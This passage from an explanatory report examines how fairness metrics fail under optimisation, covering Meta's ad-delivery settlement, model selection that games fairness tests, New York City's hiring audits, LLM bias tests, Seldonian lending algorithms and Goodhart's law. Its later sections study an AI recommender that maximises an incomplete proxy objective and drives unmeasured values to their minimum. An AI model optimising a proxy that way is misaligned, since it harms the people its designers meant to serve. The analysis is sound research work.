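Meta judged the system by the agreed targets. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), a Meta vice president, presented VRS as a way to distribute ads more equitably and accurately reported that the reviewer, Guidehouse, had confirmed compliance. But Guidehouse's job was narrow. It tested Meta's methods on artificial data and recalculated the coverage from totals that Meta supplied, getting figures that matched Meta's exactly. It did not run its own ads and, according to Imana and colleagues, it received no information about costs.

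The evidence therefore suggests that Meta complied honestly with a poor metric. It met a standard that the Justice Department had negotiated and approved. Its figures were probably right, so checking them more strictly would not have revealed the loss of reach. Better checks would have been the right response to gaming, but in this case the regulator needed a different target.

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide from the civil-rights group Upturn, proposes that such a target should count reach, cover large campaigns as well as small ones, rule out levelling down and keep any extra cost to advertisers as low as possible. The target would also define fair delivery independently of who saw ads in the past, unlike the settlement's weighting by previous impressions.

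The settlement was due to expire on June 27, 2026. The Justice Department's case history, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer and no change to that date. Unless the parties later extended the agreement, Meta no longer has to meet the targets, though the Fair Housing Act still applies to it.

### Searching for a model that passes

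The reported numbers were sound in Meta's case, but a company can also meet a fairness target with numbers that are accurate for the test data and misleading about people outside it. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes how this happens when developers train many models and keep the one that looks least discriminatory. The name comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher analyses data in many ways and reports only the analysis that gives a significant result.

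Models trained on the same task can differ noticeably in their fairness because of small choices, such as the random seed or which records go into the test set. Suppose a company trains 20 models that all have a true gap of 10 percentage points between groups. It tests each on a separate random sample, and the measured gaps follow a bell curve centred on the true gap, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single model has about a 5% chance of showing a gap below 5 points, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 62%. On average, the best-looking model appears to have a gap of 4.4 points, but its gap in use will be 10.

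Black and colleagues used mortgage records from Boston to demonstrate the problem. They trained four types of model with the Fairlearn toolkit to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women, and repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on one selected division |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
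| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Logistic regression was by far the worst on average, but someone who saw only the selected division would think it was the best. On a set of German credit records, it was also the worst on average, but its gap fell to 0.8% on one division.

A test can also mislead when the company uses the model on people unlike those in the test. In another experiment, Black and colleagues trained and tested models on mortgage records from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The random forest's gap rose from 1.0%, the smallest in Suffolk County, to 5.9% in the more rural area. The support vector machine's gap rose from 1.1% to 2.7%, and logistic regression's rose from 8.7% to 30.6%.

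A company that wanted to keep a discriminatory but profitable model could exploit either effect by choosing which test to report. A conscientious developer who tested on only one split of the data could report a similarly misleading result by accident. The experiments show how easily this could happen, but they are not evidence that any company has done it on purpose.

The problem is awkward for regulators because searching for a less discriminatory model is often desirable. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue that companies should have a legal duty to do so before they use a model that has discriminatory effects. If many models are about equally accurate, such a search could help the protected group with little loss of accuracy. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) discusses the warning that fairness gains may not carry over to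 new data, and that asking companies to report gains on their training data would invite manipulation.

The usual statistical remedy is to choose a model using one set of data and report its gap on separate data. In the example of 20 models, this would reveal a gap of about 10 points. Black and colleagues also want developers to register their fairness tests in advance and document all the analyses they run. They point out that US courts already expect people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity isn't due to chance, and they think a company that claims its model is fair should meet a comparable standard. These rules would catch both accidental and deliberate errors, but they would not help if the company had measured the wrong thing.

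### The four-fifths rule and New York City's audits

Under the four-fifths rule, a group's impact ratio (its selection rate divided by the highest group's) should be at least 80%. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) warns that equal selection rates do not show that a tool has assessed individuals properly.

The ratio also gives little information about how an employer reached it. In a hypothetical example, a screening tool selects 20 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B.

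| Employer's response | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50% |
| Select more people from A | 32 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 80% |
| Select fewer people from B | 20 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 80% |
| Attract fewer applicants from A | 20 of 62 | 40 of 100 | 81% |

The second row is the only one where a change in selection gives anyone in group A a better chance of an interview. The last row could result from an employer deliberately discouraging people in group A whom the tool would probably reject. It could also result from an employer ending a recruitment drive in group A's neighbourhoods for budget reasons. Conversely, an employer's ratio may fall when it begins such a drive, even as it hires more people from group A.

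New York City wrote this ratio into law. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in November 2021, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results before using the tool. The final rule took effect in July 2023, according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), and *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) reports that penalties start at $500 for a first violation.

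The law requires the audit but not any particular impact ratio, so the ratio is a metric rather than a constraint. An employer may still treat 80% as a target, since a lower figure would be public and could attract a lawsuit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether the audit should cover only the software or the whole hiring process, and that they let auditors decide how to interpret the evidence. An employer could therefore choose the scope that gives the better figure without breaking any rule.

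For tools that give scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Suppose half of each group scores above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to group B. The impact ratio is 100%, yet an employer that interviews only the top 20 will see nobody from group A. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of the city's proposed metrics for scores, argues more generally that these metrics miss differences in the rest of the distribution and can underestimate bias.

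Using more than one measure would make such failures easier to detect. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for AI systems that make decisions about people, calculates the impact ratio and also checks whether changing only the name on an application changes the result. If the new name turns ten approvals into rejections and ten rejections into approvals, the selection rate stays the same, even though the name has affected 20 decisions. The test also looks for lower scores that have not yet changed any decision. Meeting all these measures is harder than meeting one, but an employer could still do so with a tool that is bad at finding good workers in every group.

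### Bias tests that penalise legitimate distinctions

A test that changes only the group assumes that the group should make no difference. This is reasonable for a job application but wrong for some questions people ask language models. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of military conscription in the United States, which by law applies to men and not to women. Another of its examples is that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl a terrorist. The paper uses the term "difference awareness" for the ability to treat groups differently where appropriate.

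Suppose a bias test has 100 pairs of questions that are identical except for the group they mention. In 90 pairs the answers should be the same, and in 10 they should differ. A model that answers everything correctly gives matching answers in 90 pairs, while a model that always ignores the group gives matching answers in all 100 and so gets at least one answer wrong in each of the 10 pairs that should differ. If developers reward matching answers, this error in the test will lead them to prefer the second model, even if no one cheats.

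The people harmed may belong to the group the test was meant to protect. If a company used such a model to moderate abuse, the model might rate the two insults in Wang and colleagues' example as equally serious and underestimate the harm to Muslims.

Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions covering eight scenarios and tested ten models on them. They found that difference awareness is distinct from the other aspects of fairness that researchers measure, which is a reason to test for both, and that existing methods for reducing bias may make it worse. A model could also learn equal treatment from its other training, so the results do not establish that developers caused weak difference awareness by training models to pass bias tests.

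*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that the models often have the relevant knowledge but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. Its method first asks a model to identify any differences between the groups that matter in context, then asks it to decide. Across four benchmarks and ten models, this worked significantly better than asking for a decision in one step. Some of the damage may therefore be easy to repair without retraining.

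Deciding which distinctions a test should reward is harder. Wang and colleagues distinguish questions of fact, questions of value and questions about associations between groups and traits. Anyone can check whether conscription applies to women, but whether one insult is worse than another is a moral judgement. A developer who wanted to excuse real discrimination could claim that it reflected a legitimate difference. A test that always requires equal treatment rules out that excuse, which is an advantage in decisions about loans or jobs.

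## Whether optimising long-run outcomes directly avoids the problem

A designer who adopts a fairness criterion to help group A could drop the criterion and optimise the benefit to the group directly. A bank, for example, would choose the lending policy that most improves the group's later credit scores, within some limit on the cost. This removes one proxy, but the bank must now estimate how each decision affects people, which demographic parity does not require.

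### Giving the bank a budget

Liu and colleagues describe such a policy for their lending model:

maximise Δμ_A, subject to (highest possible profit − actual profit) < budget

They prove that the best solution is a threshold for group A, with the selection rate

min(β*, β_max)

where β* is the rate at the peak of the outcome curve and β_max is the highest rate the budget allows. Group B does not appear in the problem. Under parity, profitable loans in group B pulled lending in group A past the peak, and that can't happen here.

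In the earlier example, 15 of 100 people in group A have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 65 have a 40% chance. Lending to the middle 20 costs the bank 10 in profit and raises the group's average gain from 7.9 points to 9.4. With a budget of 4, the bank makes eight of those loans and the average gain is 8.5 points. Parity cost the bank 60 per 100 people in group A when the group was 18% of applicants. With a budget of 60, the bank still spends only 10, because lending to any of the remaining 65 would lower the average.

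All of this assumes that the bank knows how much a default lowers a borrower's score, which is 150 points in the example. The table shows what happens to group A if the bank's estimate is wrong.

| Points lost in a default, according to the bank | Budget of 10 | Budget of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15 loans, +7.9 | 15 loans, +7.9 |
| 150 (correct) | 35 loans, +9.4 | 35 loans, +9.4 |
| 40 | 35 loans, +9.4 | 60 loans, −5.6 |

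Overestimating the damage leaves the group 1.5 points worse off. Underestimating it causes the same harm as parity if the budget is large, but no harm if the budget is small. The limit on lost profit is meant to protect the bank, but it also protects borrowers from a bad outcome model, since banks usually know more about their own profits than about what later happens to their customers.

Rolf and colleagues prove a more general bound for a policy that puts a weight α on welfare and 1 − α on profit:

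loss from using predictions ≤ (1 − α) × average error in profit + α × average error in welfare

If predictions of profit are off by 1 on average and predictions of welfare by 5, the loss is at most 2 when α, the weight on welfare, is a quarter, and at most 4 when it is three-quarters. So a designer who puts more weight on welfare can lose more by measuring it badly.

### Models that must pass a test

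Another response to uncertain estimates is to refuse any model that the data do not clearly support. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), call algorithms that do this Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Ordinary training returns the model that scores best on the data. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

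where D is the training data, a(D) is the model that the algorithm returns and g measures some undesirable behaviour, with positive values being unacceptable. If δ is 5%, at most one dataset in 20 should lead to an unacceptable model. The user chooses g and δ, and whoever designs the algorithm has to make the guarantee hold.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting their university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other, with about 95% probability. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common even though its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials.

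### How ELF works

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, apply this approach to delayed impact. Liu and colleagues assumed a formula for how loans change credit scores. The new algorithm, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), needs only records of past applicants that include the decision and a later outcome, such as each person's savings rate two years on. It works like this:

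1. The bank chooses an outcome I and a benchmark τ. If group A should do no worse than it does now, τ is its average outcome under the current model, and the condition is g = τ − E[I | group A] ≤ 0.
2. The bank chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of getting a model that fails the condition.
3. ELF splits the records in two. In the experiments, 60% went to training and 40% to a safety test.
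4. Using the first part, ELF looks for an accurate model that seems likely to pass the test. It doubles the usual margin of error here, because the best of many candidates tends to look better than it is.
5. Using the second part, ELF makes a pessimistic estimate of how group A would have fared under the candidate. If even this estimate meets the benchmark, ELF returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

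The difficulty in the last step is that the records show what happened under the old model. ELF corrects for this with importance sampling, which multiplies each person's outcome by

probability of that decision under the new model ÷ probability under the old model

Suppose the old model approved 20% of a certain kind of applicant and the new one would approve 60%. Each applicant of that kind whom the old model approved then counts three times, and each one it refused counts half.

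Suppose the estimate from the weighted records is that group A's savings rate would rise by 1 percentage point, with a standard deviation of 10 points between people. If the test includes 400 people from group A and δ is 5%, the pessimistic estimate is 1 − 1.65 × 10/√400, or about 0.2, and the model passes. If the test includes only 100, the pessimistic estimate is about −0.7 and ELF returns nothing, although the estimated rise is still 1 point.

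Weber and colleagues count "No Solution Found" as fair by definition, but the bank will still make decisions, most likely with its old model. If that model treats group A badly, the safety test leaves it in place. This happens most often to small groups with few records. A bank could also defeat the test by repeating it. If it tested 20 slightly unacceptable models, each on fresh data and each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 64%.

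The guarantee also covers only models that the Seldonian algorithm trains itself, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out. This is a serious limit for lenders that buy their scores.

### The foster-care experiment

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States. The model predicted who would have a full-time job, and the researchers imagined that predictions would affect who got financial help. They had no data on the effect of such help, so they invented it:

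I = α × prediction + (1 − α) × random noise

The prediction is 1 or 0, and the noise has a different average for Black youth than for white youth. ELF had to find a model under which neither group did worse than before, with at most a 10% chance of failure for each group.

In 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that failed either of the two conditions. Logistic regression and the methods built to enforce criteria such as demographic parity or equal opportunity always failed at least one. With 1,000 records, ELF's models were 83% accurate, compared with more than 90% for the others, but the difference shrank with more data. With 4,096 records, ELF found a solution 91% of the time.

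These results are good evidence that the statistics work, but weaker evidence about long-run harm, because of the formula for I. A positive prediction adds α to a person's outcome whether or not it is correct, so a group's average depends only on its selection rate. The delayed-impact condition therefore requires only that neither group's selection rate fall. ELF did have to learn this from the records, but the rival methods that failed the condition were not set up to meet it. The experiment also left out what made parity dangerous in lending, where the same decision helps some people and hurts others.

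### Aiming at a fair future population

ELF evaluates a model using one later outcome. A bank that makes repeated lending decisions can treat them as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. The state is an applicant's group and finances, and the action is to approve or refuse. The bank can then use reinforcement learning, which finds a policy by trial and error, to maximise the total reward over time.

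Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a bank could meet a fairness criterion in every round without narrowing the gap between the groups' credit scores. They therefore treat equal decisions now and equal populations later as separate requirements. They measure the second with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far people's scores would have to move for the two groups' distributions to match. If every person in group A scored 40 points below a counterpart in group B, the distance would be 40.

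Reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and repeated changes of policy, which is why Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, take another route. They first estimate how decisions change people and then calculate one fixed policy that leads to the population they want. For each group, the chance of moving from score x to score k in one round is

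P(x → k) = Σ g(k | x, d, y) × π(d | x) × ℓ(y | x)

where the sum runs over the decisions d and the repayment outcomes y. The policy π gives the chance of each decision, ℓ gives the chance of repaying, and g gives the chance that the score then moves to k. A distribution of scores is stationary if another round leaves it unchanged. If people can eventually get from any score to any other and do not move in fixed cycles, a standard theorem says that the population approaches a single stationary distribution from any starting point. The method searches for a policy whose stationary distribution meets the chosen goals.

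A version with two score bands shows what this can involve. In group A, 30% of low scorers would repay a loan, and in group B 60% would. Repaying moves a low scorer to the high band. High scorers always get loans, and 10% of them default and drop back each round. If the bank approves a share a of low scorers and a share ρ of those would repay, the long-run share of high scorers is

aρ / (aρ + 0.1)

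To bring both groups to 75% high scorers, the bank can approve every low scorer in group A and half of those in group B. If 20% of group A and 50% of group B start with high scores, the gap falls from 30 points to 18 after one round and about 11 after two. But as long as the policy lasts, low scorers in group B are half as likely to get a loan as those in group A, even though they are twice as likely to repay. Someone who thinks fairness criteria define what applicants are owed would object to this no matter how equal the groups became.

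Rateike and colleagues simulated their method on the credit records that Liu and colleagues used, with assumed effects of repayment and refusal. A policy designed to reach equal opportunity in the long run did so and earned slightly less profit than a policy that ignored fairness. For about the first 20 rounds, though, the groups' chances of getting a loan differed widely.

### Outcomes that only a loan reveals

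A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, and it affects both the measurement of fairness and the estimation of outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that it can make measurements of equal opportunity misleading. If the bank counts only people whose repayment it has observed, every good borrower it counts received a loan, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups under any lending policy.

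The bank could fill the gap by predicting who among the refused would have repaid. For the difference between the groups' ability to repay, this gives

observed gap = true gap + (r_A × e_A − r_B × e_B)

where r is a group's refusal rate and e is the amount by which the predictor overrates the refused. Suppose 6 percentage points fewer people in group A could repay. If the bank refuses 60% of group A and overrates them by 10 points, and is right about everyone it refuses in group B, the groups look equal. An algorithm that tries to shrink the observed gap can succeed by refusing more of the people it overrates.

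The researchers' algorithm, SELLF, gives more weight to past borrowers who resemble the people it refuses, and it penalises policies whose accepted and refused applicants differ too much. They compared it with other methods in simulated lending, starting each with 1,000 units of money.

| Method | True gap in true positive rates | Final money |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward only | 38 points | 1,625 |
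| Three constrained methods that measure fairness on accepted people | 30–41 points | 1,627–1,630 |
| Constrained method that sees everyone's ability to repay | 5 points | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |

The three methods in the second row had a constraint that could never bind, so they behaved like the first row. SELLF did much better, but not everywhere. In simulated school admissions, the target was a gap of at most 5 points, and no method got below 12.

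Biased records can also distort a long-run plan. Rateike and colleagues generated 50,000 records from a past policy that approved 90% of higher-scoring white applicants but 30% of comparable Black applicants, then used them to estimate repayment and its effects. The resulting policy was fairly close to equal opportunity, but less so than one based on the true figures. It also made the most loans to Black applicants, possibly including many to people who could not repay. Its profit was about the same, so the bank would have had little reason to notice the distortion, as in the simulation by Creager and colleagues.

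A wrong assumption about how people respond can matter more than a wrong estimate of how many repay. *Equal Improvability* (2022) proposes a criterion based on whether refused applicants could improve enough to be accepted. In one of its simulations, where refused people improve less than in the main version, this criterion still narrowed the long-run gap between groups, while three others widened it.

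### Experimenting on borrowers

SELLF works only if everyone the bank might refuse also had some chance of acceptance in the past. ELF has a similar requirement, because importance sampling can't reweight decisions that nobody made. Weber and colleagues consider this requirement easy to satisfy, since many classifiers give every decision some probability. But a bank does not meet it if it approves everyone above a fixed threshold and nobody below. The outcome-based policy is supposed to find the 20 people with a 70% chance of repaying, but the unconstrained bank in the example has never lent to them, so it could not use ELF to arrive at a policy of lending to them, however many records it had.

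To learn more, the bank has to make loans that it would normally refuse. Estimating the repayment rate of the 40% group to within 10 percentage points takes

1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.1² ≈ 92 loans

About 55 of those borrowers would default and lose 150 points each so that the bank could learn not to lend to similar borrowers. Experimenting on the 70% group is easier to justify because those borrowers gain on average and the bank bears the expected loss. A cautious lender would start with small loans to borrowers just below its threshold and stop when scores began to fall.

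In other settings even this may be unacceptable. In their study of delayed costs, Valdrighi and colleagues mention the ethical problem of deciding bail by tossing a coin. SELLF trained for 500,000 simulated steps, and its designers acknowledge that learning through live decisions may be infeasible where the stakes are high. They also tried a version that refused anyone with less than a 25% chance of approval under the policy. Its gap in the lending simulation was 5 points instead of 3, so modest exploration may be enough.

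### The outcome is another proxy

Even a bank with perfect estimates has to choose which outcome to improve. If it chooses the savings rate after two years, a loan for a training course may look harmful because the borrower is still repaying it, even if the course raises her earnings for the next 20 years. A longer horizon captures the benefit but requires older data. A ten-year outcome can only be measured for people who applied at least ten years ago, and ELF assumes that the world has not changed since the data were collected.

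Averages hide losses here as they do under parity. ELF's condition holds if half of group A gains 10 points and the other half loses 9. Weber and colleagues say that users could constrain the median or the worst outcomes instead, but someone would have to foresee the need. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not prevent harms that the user never considered.

In simulations, Rateike and colleagues looked for the lending policy that maximised the share of people able to repay, provided that the lender did not lose money. When they assumed that refused applicants would work to improve their scores, the best policy refused every white applicant, whatever their score, because refusal produced good borrowers. When they assumed that refusal changed nothing, about 80% of each group ended up able to repay, but only about 40% got loans. The objective measured only whether people could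 repay a loan, not whether they received one. Requiring that good borrowers in both groups have equal chances of getting a loan would have ruled out the first policy, which is a reason to keep a fairness criterion even when optimising outcomes.

ELF is less exposed to this than a policy that maximises the outcome, because it only requires the outcome to stay above a benchmark and otherwise optimises for accuracy. The drawback is that it does not optimise for further improvements in the outcome once the benchmark is met.

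### When a simple criterion is safer

A rough outcome model can still be better than none. In the lending example, the bank only needs to know that loans to people with a 40% chance of repaying do harm on average, which almost any follow-up data would show. In Rolf and colleagues' shellfish experiment, 33 training examples were enough for useful welfare predictions, which suggests that a model may need little data when the outcome is easy to measure.

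A simple fairness criterion is safer than optimising long-run outcomes directly when nearly everyone who is selected benefits. An interview or a housing advertisement rarely hurts the person who gets it, so selecting too many people from one group does little harm, and a detailed forecast of their careers would mostly add error. This assumes that the employer doesn't meet the criterion by interviewing fewer people from the better-off group without interviewing more from the other.

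Parity can also be safer than the outcome-based policy when the scores greatly understate group A's chances of repaying. Suppose the 20 people whom the bank rates at 70% really have a 90% chance of repaying, and the 65 whom it rates at 40% really have an 80% chance. The outcome-based policy follows the ratings, stops at 35 loans and raises the group's average score by 18.4 points. Parity, with group A at 18% of applicants, leads to 60 loans and a gain of 25.9 points. Parity does better only when the error is this large. If the 65 had a 60% chance of repaying, the gain would be 14.6 points under parity and still 18.4 under the outcome-based policy.

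The third case is a bank that controls the outcome model and would profit from a finding that loans hurt group A. An independent body could estimate the effects instead, or a regulator could require the bank to raise approval rates only until borrowers stop gaining on average. In the example, that happens at a 67% chance of repaying. Using this cutoff leads to the best outcome for group A and requires much less knowledge than a full forecast.

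The case for using outcomes is stronger for loans and treatments that can do serious harm, when there are good records of what happened to people afterwards. But it rests on theory and simulation. The experiment with students used real grades, but it constrained prediction errors, not later welfare. Weber and colleagues invented the effect of their decisions, and the long-run studies assumed how scores would change. None of these studies compared a fairness criterion with an estimated outcome model on people whose later outcomes were known.

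## Whether these failures are cases of Goodhart's law

Replacing a fairness criterion with an estimate of people's later outcomes makes sense only if the criterion was the problem. If parity helped group A up to a point and then failed because the bank had to meet it too strictly, a looser rule might be enough. If parity was only weakly related to the group's welfare, loosening it would not make it useful. And if the harm came from the bank's pursuit of profit, a regulator could keep parity and restrict the bank's choices.

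Which of these failures count as cases of Goodhart's law depends on how broadly one reads the law. Manheim and Garrabrant say that people have applied it so broadly that its meaning may now be ambiguous, so they distinguish four mechanisms.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

A **regressional** effect occurs because selecting the best scores on an imperfect measure also selects for favourable errors. In the simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus random noise. If the goal and the noise vary equally, noise accounts on average for half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean. The company that picked the fairest-looking of 20 models is an extreme case, because the models all had the same true gap and differed only by luck. If their true gaps had also varied around the average of 10 points, with the same standard deviation of 3 points as the noise, the best-looking model would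 have had an apparent gap of about 2 points and a true gap of about 6. About 4 points of the apparent 8-point improvement would then have been real.

An **extremal** effect occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. This may happen because someone fitted a straight line to a short piece of a curve, or because the underlying process changes. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The lending model is a good example of an extremal effect because extra loans raise group A's average credit score only up to a point.

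In a **causal** effect, the regulator's action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which makes the grades less useful as a sign of learning. The credit bureau that raised every low score to 600 did much the same, although the proxy it spoiled was the credit score, not a fairness criterion. The hospital that tossed coins for group B's patients also changed its error rates without getting better at finding illness.

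An **adversarial** effect requires another agent with different goals. The British authorities in India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras. An employer who discourages weak applicants from group A to raise its impact ratio does something similar. The agent does not have to act in bad faith, so Meta's advertising system, which met its targets while reaching fewer people, arguably belongs here too.

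The kinds of Goodhart's law often occur together. In Coate and Loury's model of the labour market, the quota weakens the link between promotion and skill, which is a causal effect, but it does so because employers try to protect their profits.

Other failures fit none of the four, because the measure was never a good proxy for the goal. Enforcing it gave consequences to errors that already existed. A bias test that rewards identical answers where the answers should differ is wrong on those questions before any developer trains a model to pass it. Likewise, Ben-Porat and colleagues' regulator misidentified the disadvantaged group from the outset.

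### When a proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers a general explanation of why a proxy can help at first and do harm later. In its model, a designer values several attributes of the world, but resources are too limited to have more of all of them. The designer gives a machine an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the machine optimises that objective for as long as it can.

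In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers tell the machine to maximise only revenue and the quality of engagement. Suppose the site starts with 3 units of each of these two and 6.4 units of each of the other two, and none of the four can fall below zero.

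| | Revenue + engagement | Variety + well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6.0 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| At the best balance | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| When the objective is at its maximum | 14.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation process converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. If any were higher, the machine could still lower it a little to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

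This is not always a bad result, so they also identify a condition, compactness, that guarantees harm. Roughly, it means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either undesirable or requires more resources than are available. If it holds, optimising any incomplete objective will eventually push total value below any given level, provided that some attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough.

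Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because the guarantee depends on how far the missing attributes can fall. In Neth's example, the total value is happiness plus beauty, neither can go below zero, and the limit on resources is

2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20

A machine that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, its total value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 units of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, even though compactness holds in both cases.

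Compactness is too strong because it rules out any scale of value with a worst level, and proxies can fail on such scales too.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some missing attribute starts above its minimum and every feasible state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than the starting state. Optimising the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than they were at the start, though value may rise at first or fall immediately. Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" if small improvements in it near the starting point also improve what people care about.

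Group A's selection rate could be an incomplete objective of this kind, since it counts loans and leaves out defaults. A bank that maximised it would lend to everyone in the group, whose average score would fall by 29.6 points in the worked example. Demographic parity does not require this, because a bank satisfies it equally well by lending to everybody or to nobody. An extra loan to group B can either narrow or widen the gap in selection rates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems assume a proxy that always improves with more of any attribute it counts, so they do not cover parity.

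One of their remedies does apply here. Requiring the machine to keep every missing attribute at its current level prevents it from gaining by sacrificing them. A rule that no group may end up worse off than before works similarly. Neth's objection to their remedy is that people use proxies because they cannot measure everything they value, and a machine can hardly protect an attribute that nobody can measure.

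### How large the errors can get

Another line of work asks what happens to the goal when someone selects only the candidates with the highest proxy scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. They assume at first that ξ is independent of G. The answer depends mostly on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often it takes extreme values.

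If the goal and the discrepancy between it and the measure both follow bell curves, there is little to worry about, because the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy has a somewhat thicker, exponential tail, stricter selection eventually stops improving the goal but does no damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful.

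They find the strong version when the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy has a heavy tail, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1, the density of the error falls with the fifth power of its size, and an institution accepts everyone who scores above 10. Every accepted candidate has a large error, and candidates of lower quality need larger errors to pass. With this kind of tail, the larger the error a candidate needs, the further the actual error exceeds it on average. Accepted candidates with a quality of 0 therefore score 13.3 on average, while those with a quality of 1 score 13.0, so higher scores among accepted candidates tend to indicate lower quality.

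Even a measure that correlates highly with the goal can be unsafe for strict selection. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for such heavy tails, a correlation of 0.9 is safe only for picking roughly the top half of candidates, and picking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal also has a heavy tail, and it is thicker than the discrepancy's, the measure remains excellent however strict the selection.

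*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal and distinguishes four outcomes.

| Outcome | As selection on the proxy gets stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The proxy becomes uninformative, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
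| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

If the goal and the discrepancy are normally distributed and the goal varies more, the outcome is benign whether or not the two are independent. Dependence changes only how much of a high score reflects the goal. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4 and the discrepancy a variance of 1, about 80% of an extreme score reflects the goal when they are independent, and 71% when their covariance is 1.

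Dependence matters much more in their heavy-tailed example. Large discrepancies there tend to occur when the goal is low, so strict selection drives the goal to zero. If the discrepancy were independent of the goal, the goal would only fall back to its ordinary average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang counted that outcome as strong Goodhart, but Majka and El-Mhamdi classify it as weak in their table. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster in the dependent example when the discrepancy's tail is lighter.

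Independence is implausible for loans, because parity counts every loan as equally good for group A, and this is least accurate for the people most likely to default, whom the bank lends to last. But the harm in the lending model doesn't depend on a heavy tail, since a default never lowers a borrower's score by more than 150 points. The harm comes from the order in which the bank lends, which neither paper models.

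El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommendation system is a closer parallel. The system's designers underestimate how much past recommendations change what a user wants. Although their measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction across 100,000 settings of the system, the setting that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, gave a real satisfaction of only 986. Another setting would have given 56,539.

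### Harm that appears as enforcement tightens

The argument for calling the lending result a Goodhart effect is that the group's welfare rises and then falls as pressure on the bank increases. This is clearest in the version with fines, where group A makes up 18% of applicants and the fine is set per 100 applicants for each percentage point of difference between the groups' selection rates.

| Rule | Gap in selection rates | Average score change in A |
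|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 45 points | +7.9 |
| Fine of 0.2 | 25 points | +9.4 |
| Fine above 0.36 | None | −5.6 |
| Regulator sets both selection rates at 35% | None | +9.4 |

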